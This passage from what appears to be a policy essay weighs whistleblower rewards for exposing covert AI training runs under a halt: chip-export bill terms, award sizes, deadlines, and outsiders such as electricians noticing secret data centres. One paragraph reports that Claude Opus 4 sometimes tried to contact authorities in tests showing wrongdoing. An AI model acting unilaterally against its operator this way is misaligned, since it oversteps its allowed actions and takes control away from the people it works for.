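Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, people could report anonymously, though they might have to identify themselves to collect an award. Foreigners would qualify. Anyone seeking an award would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury, and the Commerce Department could bar people who repeatedly filed reports that were not credible. Violations of the remote access rule should count, because the rule is part of the export regulations. A company that trained illegally on chips it had bought lawfully at home would not be breaking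 export law, so the bill offers nothing to people who report it.

The awards could also be too small. The maximum civil penalty for illegally exporting 325 H100s is about $20 million, of which the whistleblower would get $2 million to $6 million. For 33 H100s, the award would be $200,000 to $600,000, which an AI engineer with valuable shares might easily turn down.

The timetable does not suit a halt either. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, by which time a 90-day training run could be two-thirds finished. Compliance and internal audit staff would generally lose their claim to a reward unless they had first told the company and waited 120 days. Exceptions apply if the company is obstructing an investigation or if a report is necessary to prevent serious financial harm, but not for other dangers. A halt law should drop the waiting period, since the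 company would be warned and could finish the whole training run before investigators heard about it.

Someone would still have to investigate the tips abroad. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the Commerce Department's export bureau had only 11 officers overseas checking how buyers use American goods, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*.

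### When AI does the research

A secret project may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research. If automation cut the number of people who knew from 200 to 10, and each still had a 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would fall from 87% to 10%. Each of the ten would need an 18% chance of reporting to bring it back to 87%. A company could also choose ten people more carefully than 200, so the chance of a report could be lower than 10%.

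Better rewards would make up for some of this. Everyone in a group of ten would know that the first to defect might collect millions and escape prison. Authorities could also run sting operations, which Scher proposes for catching researchers willing to join covert projects. Any new recruit might then be working for the police, and a company that feared this would find it harder to hire even the few people it needed.

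Some people have suggested that the AI itself might report its operator. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes tried to contact the authorities in tests that presented it with serious wrongdoing. Regulators should not rely on this behaviour, because a company running a secret project could train it out of the system or cut the system off from the internet.

A stronger reply is that even an automated project depends on outsiders. Its chips come from a dealer, its power from a utility and its money through a bank. An electrician may notice an expensive cooling system in a building that is supposed to be empty, and an accountant may wonder why a consultancy is buying servers. If 50 such people each had a 0.2% chance of making a report that led investigators to the project, the total chance of such a report would rise from 10% to 18%. Rewards should therefore be open to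 suppliers' staff, who would need to know which signs to look for.

Outsiders are least likely to expose the smallest projects. MIRI's simulation includes a network of two sites with 16 H100s each. The owner could install all four servers without hiring anyone, and the dealer who sold them, the landlord and the power company might have no reason to suspect anything unusual.
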